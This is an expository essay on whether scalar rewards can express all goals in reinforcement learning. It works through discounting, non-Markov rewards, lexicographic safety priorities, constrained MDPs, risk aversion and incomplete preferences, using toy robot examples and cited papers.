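Suppose t is a wait for a lift, with γ(t) = ½. One gamble gives a ⅔ chance of the wait followed by A and a ⅓ chance of B with no wait. The other gives a ⅔ chance of the wait followed by B and a ⅓ chance of A with no wait. The axiom requires indifference between them. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and the wait earns 1, then A after the wait is worth 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 and B after the wait is worth 3, so both gambles are worth 5⅓. With γ(t) = 1, each outcome has a probability of ½, and the axiom requires the owner not to care which history the wait delays,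 even if one is far better.

Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty history.

To see why the axioms are sufficient, substitute the empty history for B and write r(t) for the utility of t on its own. The term for B is zero, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) leaves exactly this formula. Applying it repeatedly gives

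r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …,

which is the return with a discount that varies from step to step. In the other direction, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom, as one can check by substitution. Setting the empty history to zero also removes the freedom to shift utilities up or down. The reward is therefore unique except for its scale, which is why adding a constant to every reward can change the goal.

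The result is close to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's. The new axiom amounts to additivity if γ(t) is 1 for every step, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number.

The two counterexamples fall outside the theorem for different reasons. The basement light is ruled out before the axioms apply, because Bowling and colleagues count policies that produce identical histories as equally good. The guard robot violates temporal γ-indifference. The utility gap between S and N is +1 after a north check and −1 after a south check, so γ(N) and γ(S) would need opposite signs.

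This formula uses two numbers per step, a reward and a discount, but Sutton states the reward hypothesis in terms of a single signal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that memoryless preferences may need a multiplier signal as well as a reward. When the goal belongs to an outside designer, Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it. The signal is then one number, but it depends on earlier steps, so the agent needs some memory to predict it. A designer can also treat a multiplier below 1 as a chance of stopping, as with an ordinary discount factor, but multipliers above 1, which Pitis allows, have no similar interpretation.

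### Adding two Markov rewards

Goals can fail these conditions even when they are built from parts that satisfy them. Suppose a caretaker robot spends each day either tidying the lobby or servicing the boiler. Tidying is worth 1.5 to the tenants, who discount by 0.5 per day, and servicing is worth 1 to the landlord, who discounts by 0.9. Each side's goal has a Markov reward. The building's manager wants to maximise the sum of the two returns, which over two days looks like this:

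| Plan | Tenants' return | Landlord's return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, tidy | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Tidy, service | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.40 |
| Service, tidy | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Service, service | 0 | 1.9 | 1.90 |

The best plan is to tidy today and service the boiler tomorrow. But if there is only one day, tidying is better, scoring 1.5 against 1 for servicing the boiler. Adding a day of tidying before both options reverses their order. This violates memorylessness, so no Markov reward can represent the sum. A robot that recalculated the sum every morning would tidy every day, each time planning to service the boiler the next day.

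Pitis, Bailey and Ba, in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, connect their version of this result to human procrastination. They start from the vNM axioms, dynamic consistency (the agent doesn't abandon its plan merely because time has passed) and Pareto indifference (if two outcomes are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall). Together with the vNM axioms, Pareto indifference makes the overall utility a weighted sum of the separate ones. For two objectives with utilities u₁ and u₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, adding a step t in front of a history h gives

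u(t·h) = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + w₁γ₁u₁(h) + w₂γ₂u₂(h).

If γ₁ = γ₂, the last two terms are a fixed multiple of u(h), and the sum has a Markov reward. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, the step changes the balance between the objectives, which in general no single multiplier can reproduce.

The caretaker robot can stick to its plan if it multiplies the tenants' reward on day n by 0.5ⁿ and the landlord's by 0.9ⁿ, counting today as day 0. With these weights, servicing beats tidying tomorrow by 0.9 to 0.75. The robot only has to know how many days have passed. Pitis (2023) proves in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that Markov aggregation is impossible when discount factors may vary between objectives, and proposes a practical scheme that uses non-Markov rewards. Because so little memory is needed here, the result is a stronger objection to ignoring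 the past than to scalar reward.

### How much memory does a goal need?

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that all of these examples, apart from the basement light, only show that the chosen state was too small. If the state contains the whole history, any reward is Markov, including the one built from changes in utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding past information to the state when preferences aren't memoryless. Bowling and colleagues propose the same remedy for a risk-sensitive goal. They also report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the entailment counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states. Abel and colleagues held the state fixed in their theorem, so it doesn't conflict with any of this. They worry about rewards based on history because the number of possible histories grows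 too quickly for an agent to learn from them.

How serious that is depends on how much of the past the goal needs. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives what must be remembered from the preferences, whereas earlier models usually chose it in advance, such as a person's wealth or habits. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, every plan for the future is equally good after either, and they remain equivalent after any further step they share. Under the paper's axioms, the merged histories form the smallest state that still allows step-by-step evaluation.

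Applied to a guard robot that has completed 20 of its 40 checks, the same rule gives very different answers for different goals:

| Goal for the 40 checks | What the robot must remember | Possible values after 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check each door at least once | Which doors it has checked | 3 |
| Check both doors equally often | How many checks were at the north door | 21 |
| An arbitrary ranking of all patrols | In the worst case, every check so far | 2²⁰, about 1 million |

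Haskell's results cover only problems with a fixed final period, but they allow preferences that a sum of rewards can't represent. One function combines current consumption with the value of the future, and another reduces uncertainty about the future to a single number. Both may depend on the remembered past. Finding the smallest state therefore doesn't guarantee that a scalar reward exists on it. If the preferences also satisfy the vNM axioms, a reward exists, but the state may still be huge.

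Even a simple goal can require a huge number of states, because each independent yes-or-no fact that the robot has to remember doubles the number. If a building has 20 doors and the robot has to check each of them in any order, remembering which ones it has checked multiplies the number of states by about a million. An agent could not realistically learn about every state separately, although one that used what the states have in common might manage well. The problem is easier when the agent only has to remember a few running totals. Peng, Tian and Fain study goals that apply a nonlinear function to the accumulated totals of several rewards, and they add the time and those totals to the state. For smooth functions and a fixed number of objectives, their approximation algorithm takes pseudopolynomial time, so it is practical as long as the numbers involved are not too large.

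Someone also has to work out what to remember. *Rewarding Behaviors* partly automates this. The designer describes the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and an algorithm generates the extra state variables. Reward machines do a similar job with an explicit diagram of the task's stages. The designer still has to describe the goal in both approaches, and the description can be short only if the goal has some regularity.

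The memory has to be available to the agent's policy as well as to whoever calculates the reward. Suppose the guard robot's owner remembers the first check and gives a reward of 1 if the second check is at the other door, but the robot can't tell the first check from the second and remembers neither. If it checks the north door with probability p each time, its expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. A robot that remembers its first check can always get the full reward of 1.

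## Which goals need more than one number?

A reward that depends on the whole history can represent any goal that satisfies the four vNM axioms. If the preferences violate continuity or independence, no utility function represents them, and extra memory doesn't help. Designers often specify such goals. Strict priorities violate continuity, penalties for variance violate independence, and limits on an average cost violate both.

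### Strict priorities

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot prefers whichever policy is more likely to avoid accidents during a run, and considers deliveries only to break ties. This is a lexicographic preference. It ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, by first letter, then by second letter if the first letters match, and so on.

The owner's preferences violate continuity. The owner prefers 100 safe deliveries to 10, and prefers either to an accident. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between 100 safe deliveries and an accident to be exactly as good as a certain 10. No such gamble exists, because any chance of an accident makes the gamble worse than the certain 10, and with no chance of an accident it is better.

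In the 1950s the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his theorem this way: preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be given a list of d numbers so that the preferred lottery has the lexicographically higher list of expected values. If continuity also holds, one number is enough, which is the vNM theorem. An owner whose preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other three axioms must therefore be ranking by priority, even if they don't think of the goal that way.

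A finite list of numbers may be too short when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose two accidents are infinitely worse than one, three are infinitely worse than two, and so on. These preferences satisfy Hausner's three axioms, but each extra accident needs its own number in the list. The version with a finite d needs an assumption that excludes such cases.

Hausner's theorem does not determine d. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two numbers are enough, which they call "Safety First". It says that there is a critically unsafe outcome o† such that, for any lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and any ε above 0,

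εo† + (1−ε)p ≺ q.

The slightest chance of o† outweighs any difference between safe outcomes. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each has a utility of (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and o† has a utility of (−1, 0). The expected value of the first component is then minus the probability of an accident.

To get from utilities to rewards, Shakerinava and colleagues use memorylessness, as in the scalar case. Putting a step e in front of a sequence τ gives

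u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

This looks like the earlier formula, but r(e) is now a list of rewards and the discount Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix can rescale each entry of the list and add multiples of an entry to the ones below it. This never changes the ranking, because a lower entry counts only when the higher ones tie.

Under Safety First, the matrix has a specific job. For a step with delivery reward r and discount γ that doesn't end the run, the formula becomes

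- safety: u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)
- deliveries: u₂(e·τ) = [1 + u₁(τ)]r + γu₂(τ)

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose the robot makes one delivery, then faces a 10% risk of an accident, and makes one more delivery if there is no accident, with no discounting. The run after the first delivery is worth (−0.1, 0.9), so the whole run is worth (−0.1, 1.8). This is right, since the robot has a 90% chance of making two deliveries. Earlier work typically used a diagonal matrix, which keeps the objectives separate. The second number would then be 1.9, because the first delivery would count even if an accident followed, although all accidents are equally bad under Safety First.

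An ordinary finite, discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true with lexicographic rewards, provided that every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1. Their safety-first matrix has a 1 in the top-left corner, because the probability of an accident isn't discounted, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. With a fixed deadline, working backwards from the last step still gives the same kind of policy, as long as the state includes the time left.

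### How large a weight is enough?

The owner could instead use scalarisation: multiply the probability of safety by a large weight W, add the expected number of deliveries, and maximise the total. Suppose a careful policy has a safety probability of 0.999 and makes 10 deliveries, while a hasty one has 0.998 and makes 100. The careful policy wins if

0.999W + 10 > 0.998W + 100,

which means that W must exceed 90,000.

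The same method works for any finite set of policies. Let δ be the smallest nonzero gap in safety between two of them, and D the largest gap in deliveries. Then any W above D/δ reproduces the priority ranking exactly. A finite MDP has infinitely many randomised policies but only finitely many deterministic ones that depend on the current state alone, and the best of those are as good as any randomised policy. So in any one known environment, some W makes exactly the owner's favourite policies optimal.

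However, no W reproduces the owner's ranking of all the randomised policies. Suppose an idle policy makes no deliveries and has a safety probability of 0.999. The owner prefers it to any policy that is hasty with probability q above 0 and careful otherwise, because it is slightly safer. The weighted sum gives the same ranking only if W exceeds 90,000 + 10,000/q, which grows without limit as q approaches 0.

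The weight W also has to change with the environment. If the careful and hasty policies differ in safety by one in a million instead of one in a thousand, W has to exceed 90 million. The gap could be smaller still in another building, so no single W works in every environment. Very large weights also cause rounding errors. Near 90 million, the 32-bit floating-point numbers common in machine learning are 8 apart, so adding one delivery to a total of that size leaves it unchanged.

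How much this matters depends on whether the owner really has a strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, and that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. If an owner would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident for 90 more deliveries, a large finite W describes their preferences better than a strict priority does. Strict priority is also awkward to learn, because an agent has only estimates of accident probabilities. Two estimates are almost never equal, so the agent would hardly ever consider deliveries. For reasons like this, some lexicographic algorithms allow each objective a little slack, which reintroduces trade-offs.

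Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, goes much further and argues that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce an artificial general intelligence, because its rewards are real numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any given number. Deliveries don't add up like this for an owner who puts safety first, because no number of them outweighs an accident. Alexander shows that real numbers can't accurately measure structures that lack this property, and he argues that an artificial general intelligence should have no problem with tasks whose rewards have such a structure. He also suggests two changes to reinforcement learning that would remove the obstacle.

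Scalar rewards can't represent every strict priority exactly, but it doesn't follow that they are insufficient for intelligence. Real numbers can rank any countable set of outcomes, even lexicographically, and the difficulty appears only when the numbers must also add up or average correctly. In a finite environment, a large enough weight W on the higher-priority goal still produces the right behaviour, so an agent could learn to respect strict priorities from rewards that don't represent them perfectly.

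### Limits on an average

Designers often want to maximise one thing while limiting another, such as making as many deliveries as possible while averaging at most one complaint a month. A constrained MDP expresses this with several reward functions. The agent maximises the expected return from the main reward while keeping the expected return from each of the others above a threshold.

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a small example to show how this differs from an ordinary MDP. There are two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or go right, which earns +1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. In the right state it can only stay, which earns +1 under both. Only the first step counts (γ = 0), and the expected second reward must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the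 left with probability 0.75, three of its policies do as follows:

| Policy in the left state | Main reward | Second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | −0.5 | No |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Go right with probability ⅓ | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The randomised policy is the best one within the limit, but which policy is best also depends on the probability of starting on the left. If the agent always starts there, it must always stay. If it starts there at most half the time, it should always go right. So the best policy may have to randomise, and there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point.

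The obvious way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum, r₀ + λr₁. Going right from the left state then earns 1 − λ, and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always goes right and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always stays and gives up half of the main reward it could have had. At λ = 1, the correct weight according to the usual theory of constrained optimisation, every policy is equally good, so the reward doesn't distinguish the correct policy from one that breaks the limit. Szepesvári points out that this failure is general, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one may have none.

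The fix is to keep adjusting λ during learning, raising it when the agent breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this worked when λ changed faster than the policy. When λ changed more slowly, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting if it means that one fixed reward function is enough for every problem. He is more sympathetic to it as advice about research, since methods for a single reward are useful parts of methods for several rewards.

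Constrained MDPs are a type of convex MDP, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and action. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that stationary reward functions, which always assign the same reward to a given state and action, can't express these goals. This result doesn't cover rewards that change as the policy changes, like the one with an adjustable λ.

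Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the axioms. In their example, two actions produce four histories:

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The expected second reward must again be at least 0. Let A be a coin toss between RL and RR, and let B be LL with certainty. A is better because its expected second reward is 0, which is within the limit, while B's is −1, which is not. Now replace each with a coin toss between itself and RR. The mixture with A has an expected main reward of ¼ and an expected second reward of ½, while the mixture with B has ½ and 0. Both are within the limit and the mixture with B has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

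They give a similar example for continuity, but mistakenly treat RR as breaking the limit, although its second reward is +1. Using LL as the option that breaks the limit fixes the example. The owner prefers A to a coin toss between LR and RR, which is also within the limit but has a main reward of 0, and prefers that coin toss to LL. Any mixture of A and LL that gives LL some probability breaks the limit and is worse than the coin toss, while A on its own is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as the coin toss.

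Both violations happen because the limit applies to an average. A good result in one branch of a lottery offsets a bad result in another, even though only one of them will occur. If the owner instead wants first to minimize the chance of any run exceeding the limit, and only then to maximize the main reward, the goal is a strict priority and independence holds.

### Risk

An agent may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble has a higher average return of 5.5. A goal can express this aversion to risk in several ways, which differ in the axioms they satisfy.

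Economists usually apply a concave function f to the return, so that each extra unit adds less, and maximise the expectation of f(G). With a square root, the certain 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble scores 1.66. These preferences satisfy all the vNM axioms, because f(G) is another utility function over histories. The agent only needs enough memory to work out how much each new reward changes f(G). If rewards are undiscounted, a step that raises the return from 0 to 5 earns 2.24, and one that raises it from 20 to 25 earns 0.53.

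Without memory, a scalar reward generally cannot express the square root, logarithm or exponential utility of another reward's return. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if two Markov rewards with the same fixed γ of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This rules out a Markov reward for any of those three utilities when the original Markov reward is non-trivial. They note exceptions when only the trajectories possible in one environment matter, for example when the agent can never revisit a state before the end.

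The fixed discount matters more than this suggests. Take the exponential utility 1 − e^(−αG), where G is an undiscounted total and α sets the degree of caution. For a step with reward r followed by a history h,

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)u(h).

This has the form that Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr) that varies by step. The discount stays between 0 and 1 as long as the original rewards aren't negative. So at least one standard kind of risk aversion needs no memory if the discount can vary.

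Penalising variance violates independence, and adding memory cannot fix this, because expected utility is linear in probabilities and variance is not. Suppose an owner scores a lottery by its mean return minus 0.2 times its variance. The owner prefers a certain 12 to a certain 10, but prefers a coin toss between 10 and 0, which scores 5 − 5 = 0, to a coin toss between 12 and 0, which scores 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. This second preference is also strange, because the coin toss with 12 is never worse than the one with 10 and is sometimes better.

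Criteria based on tail risk, which depend only on the worst outcomes, also violate independence. Suppose the owner scores a lottery by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. A guaranteed 4 then scores higher than a guaranteed 3. But if the robot has a 10% chance of breaking down and earning 0 whatever it does, both options score 0, and the owner no longer prefers the 4.

Bowling and colleagues put variance penalties in the wrong category. In their example, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses an action that earns 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They blame this on temporal γ-indifference, their condition for a Markov reward, and say that adding memory to the state overcomes it. Memory does allow a reward that makes this policy optimal. But it can't reproduce the owner's preferences,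 as a penalty of 3 times the variance shows:

- Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a score of 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75.
- Choosing the opposite always gives a total of 1, with a score of 1.

The two policies differ only after the agent has received a 1, when one ends with a total of 2 and the other with a total of 1. The owner prefers a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 1, so independence requires preferring the policy that leads to 2. With the variance penalty, the owner prefers the other policy, so the example also violates independence. Earlier in the same paper, Bowling and colleagues say that independence is closely connected to risk aversion.

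### Rankings built from several totals

Strict priorities and constraints are two ways of ranking policies by several expected returns at once. Skalse and Abate study such rankings in a fixed environment where all the objectives share a discount factor. They prove that if a scalar Markov reward produces such a ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards also produces it.

A policy's value under a Markov reward is linear in its visit counts. A ranking that depends only on k expected returns must treat policies with the same k returns as tied. If a Markov reward reproduces that ranking, it must give tied policies the same value. Because the value is also linear in the visit counts, it can only be a weighted sum of the k returns, perhaps plus a constant. The result resembles John Harsanyi's theorem in welfare economics, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from similar conditions.

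Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out strict priorities, constraints, counting how many objectives reach their targets, and maximising the lowest return. To see why the last is ruled out, suppose a robot has one parcel to take to either of two floors, and its owner wants to maximise the expected number of parcels for the worse-served floor. Always choosing the same floor leaves the other with an expected 0 parcels, while a coin toss gives each an expected ½. The coin toss is better than either option it mixes, which violates independence.

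Skalse and Abate suggest that this goal may need a policy that changes with the rewards already collected. Their suggestion fits a slightly different goal, in which the owner cares about how many parcels each floor actually receives. With two parcels, delivering one to each floor guarantees that the worse-served floor gets one, while tossing a coin for each parcel achieves this only half the time. The expected value of the lowest total is an expected utility, so a scalar reward with memory can represent it. The original goal, the lowest of the expected totals, is not an expected utility, but a randomised policy without memory can always maximise it.

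Some researchers use a vector of rewards instead of a single number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, extends Abel and colleagues' work on sets of acceptable policies and proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional Markov reward. In the guard robot example, a second number can replace memory. The robot earns (1, 0) for checking the north door and (0, 1) for checking the south door, and both totals must be at least 1. NS and SN earn (1, 1) and pass, while NN earns (2, 0) and SS earns (0, 2), so both fail.

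The restriction to deterministic policies matters in this example because a robot that tosses a coin before each check has expected totals of (1, 1) and passes, even though half of its patrols are bad. Bowling and colleagues agree that vector rewards can express strictly more than scalar Markov rewards, but point out that the extra goals violate at least one of their axioms.

### Goals about what could happen

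Some instructions concern what an agent could do. For example, a robot can follow the instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about possibility and necessity. They formalise these tasks with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. For instance, the robot could get 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return to the start.

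Skalse and Abate prove that when a task depends on the environment, some ordinary reward can rank policies correctly in any one environment, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless that dependence makes no real difference. Suppose a storeroom door opens from the inside in one building but locks behind the robot in another. If the robot enters and stays, its history may be the same in both buildings, but it deserves a penalty only in the second. A designer who knows about the lock can penalise that room. Skalse and Abate object that listing all such states is laborious, and that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments.

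The modal reward is itself a single number, so this doesn't show that one number is too few. An ordinary reward lacks information about the environment. If the robot's observations included a floor plan with the locks marked, the two histories would differ and a scalar reward could assign them different values. There are still good reasons to want such goals. A robot trained in a simulation that underestimates some danger may be safer if it avoids not just accidents but also states from which one could easily happen.

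### Valuing the choice itself

Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. The agent chooses each action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the expected return from taking a and continuing from there, and a higher β means that the agent favours better actions more strongly. The bonus is 1/β times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. With β = 1 and two actions that are each worth 10, tossing a coin between them is worth 10 + ln 2, or about 10.69, although under the independence axiom it should be worth exactly 10.

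Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, responds by separating chance from choice. Independence continues to apply to randomness in the environment, but not to the agent's own selection between actions, for which he proposes two other conditions:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. In addition, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
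- Monotonicity: better actions get higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of the choice.

With at least three actions, and given the usual axioms for the environment, these conditions hold exactly when the agent uses the exponential rule and the entropy bonus. The rule is exponential because the ratio for actions a and b times the ratio for b and c must equal the ratio for a and c. Adding differences in value must therefore multiply the ratios, and only an exponential function that rises with value does this. Pitis interprets the bonus as the worth of being able to choose, compared with having the same lottery imposed.

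He acknowledges that the condition linking probability to lost value is a strong assumption and that much of the argument depends on it. The conditions are also implausible for actions that are nearly the same. If the agent in the example gets a duplicate of one of its two actions, the value rises from 10.69 to about 11.10, although the agent can't do anything new. The environment's rewards are still single numbers here, but the usual theory can't express the bonus, because it depends on the probabilities with which the agent chose and not only on what it did.

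### Are these goals irrational?

Bowling and colleagues reply to several of these examples that their theorem is about goals someone can express rationally, and that constrained MDPs don't always fit that notion of a goal. If the axioms are requirements of rationality, a preference that violates them is not a counterexample to the theorem.

This reply is fairly convincing for independence. An owner who penalises variance can prefer a gamble that is never better and sometimes worse. In Szepesvári's example, the agent plans to go right one time in three if it finds itself on the left. But if it solves the problem again once it learns that it is on the left, the solution is always to stay. It must either abandon its plan or stick to one it would no longer choose. An owner may still have a sensible reason to limit an average. With a fleet of a thousand robots, limiting the average roughly limits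 something that will actually happen, such as the number of complaints the whole fleet receives in a month. But then the relevant outcome is the fleet's history, and the owner could assign a utility to that without breaking any axiom.

The case for requiring continuity is much weaker. A lexicographic agent, which puts one goal strictly ahead of another, has complete and transitive preferences, respects independence and, under Shakerinava and colleagues' conditions, has the same kind of optimal policy as an ordinary agent. I doubt many people hold such preferences, since a robot that put safety strictly first would never make a delivery if leaving the depot added even a slight risk. Strict priorities are therefore implausible in many settings, but that doesn't make them incoherent.

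The reply also changes what the reward hypothesis claims. Sutton's sentence covers all of what we mean by goals and purposes, and people do state goals as limits and priorities. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, relies on this when it calls its tasks natural and intuitive to describe. If only preferences that satisfy the axioms count as goals, then by definition these examples can't refute the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues avoid this circularity because they don't claim that every goal satisfies the axioms.

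A designer may also set a limit without having unusual preferences. They may want at most one complaint a month but not know how many deliveries a complaint is worth. A suitable exchange rate between deliveries and complaints may exist, but the designer can't find it until they know what the robot can achieve in a particular building.

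## What if preferences are incomplete or go in circles?

A designer with all the relevant information may still be unable to say how many deliveries a complaint is worth, because they don't rank some pairs of outcomes, even as equal. Such preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function represents them. Preferences can also go in circles, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, which violates transitivity. Circular preferences are hard to defend in one person, but they arise easily when a designer pools the judgements of many people, as the developers of language models do.

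### Incomparable or equally good?

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If they are indifferent, the two are equally good for them, so they would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it. If they would still have no preference, they have a preferential gap between the egg (A) and the album (B), written A ∥ B, which means that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. Thornley (2023) uses this example in *There are no coherence theorems* to explain why having to choose doesn't imply complete preferences, because a person can pick the egg arbitrarily without being indifferent.

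Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and usually apply it to values. In Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) discusses, a career as a lawyer seems neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Some philosophers reply that it is vague whether one career is better or the two are equal. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls "on a par". These readings make little difference for a scalar reward, which can't represent vagueness or parity because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

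The economist Robert Aumann was an early critic of the completeness axiom. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without this axiom. In one of his examples, a person compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. They prefer the cocoa when coffee is likely and the lottery when coffee is unlikely, but there may be no exact probability at which they switch.

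The usual proof of the vNM theorem needs a probability that makes a lottery exactly as good as a certain outcome. For the jeweller, a 30% chance of NS (otherwise NN) was exactly as good as a certain SS. A less decided jeweller might prefer SS when the chance of NS is 20% or lower, prefer the lottery when it is 40% or higher, and have no preference in between. This is a gap in the jeweller's preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent jeweller would prefer the lottery once the chance rose from 30% to 31%.

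### Utility functions that must all agree

Incomplete preferences still have a numerical representation if they satisfy the other axioms. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replace the single utility function with a set U of them:

A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's for every u in U.

A transitive preference has such a representation if and only if it satisfies independence and a continuity condition. Continuity here means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. The theorem also requires the set of outcomes to be compact, which is true of any finite set.

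Two utility functions are enough to represent the undecided jeweller's preferences. Both give NS a utility of 1 and NN a utility of 0, but one gives SS 0.2 and the other gives it 0.4. A coin toss between NS and NN has an expected utility of 0.5, so both functions rank it above SS, and the jeweller prefers it. A 30% chance of NS, with NN otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.3. That is above 0.2 but below 0.4, so the two functions rank it differently against SS, and the jeweller has no preference between them.

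Adding a third function that gives SS 0.3 would not change the preferences represented, because it agrees whenever the other two do. An early manuscript under the same title, signed Manolo (2002), proves that two sets of functions represent the same preferences only if they generate the same functions through weighted sums with non-negative weights, added constants and limits.

The function with 0.3 respects, on its own, every strict preference the jeweller has. Aumann looked for single functions of this kind, and under the theorem's conditions one always exists. The manuscript objects that nobody can recover the original preferences from it. An agent using only 0.3 would strictly prefer a 31% chance of NS to a certain SS, and nobody could tell from the number that the jeweller had no view on that choice.

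The set U has surprising consequences for gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the person has no preference between the contents, because a dollar doesn't settle the choice between egg and album. But both boxes are equally likely to hold the egg, so if every function in U values the dollar, every function gives the left box a higher expected utility. Under this representation, the person must therefore prefer the left box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses such cases, which are called "opaque sweetening". *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman, 2024) presents another puzzle about gambles, develops a new theory of choice in response, and examines whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires complete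 preferences.

A designer can use the set in reinforcement learning by turning each utility function into its own reward, equal to the change in that utility. The reward is then a list, as it was for strict priorities, but policies are compared differently. One policy is at least as good as another only if its expected return is at least as high on every entry. If neither policy meets this condition, the pair is unranked.

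### A charge against the reward hypothesis

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use incomparability to argue that the reward hypothesis assumes more than it appears to. To be expressed as a Markov reward, a goal must satisfy Bowling and colleagues' five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of experiences. Abel and colleagues doubt that happiness and justice can always be ranked against each other. They also ask what common measure could apply to a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, and they quote Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length.

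The stick and the ball are hard to compare only because nobody has said in what respect to compare them. A designer who gives a robot a goal has already specified that outcomes should be compared by how well they serve it. Happiness and justice are a better example, because both can be relevant to the same decision without settling it.

People can rank two outcomes without a common scale for saying how much better one is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* recommends "incommensurable" for things that share no scale of measurement and "incomparable" for things that have no ranking. Completeness rules out only incomparability. The four vNM axioms together require a common scale by giving meaning to differences in utility.

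Still, the charge is correct about completeness. Even with unlimited memory, a scalar reward can't represent a preferential gap, because expected returns are numbers and any two numbers can be compared. Abel and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should be aware of what reward assumes and open to other ways of describing goals, but not that they should abandon it.

### Trading down to a worse egg

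If gaps in an agent's preferences left it worse off by its own standards, a designer would have a good reason to fill them in. The usual argument that gaps do this harm is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together make it give up something for nothing.

Suppose an agent has the egg (A) and knows that two offers are coming. It can swap the egg for the album (B), and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar (A−). It prefers A to A− but has a gap between the album and either version of the egg. Its preferences don't rule out accepting either offer. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

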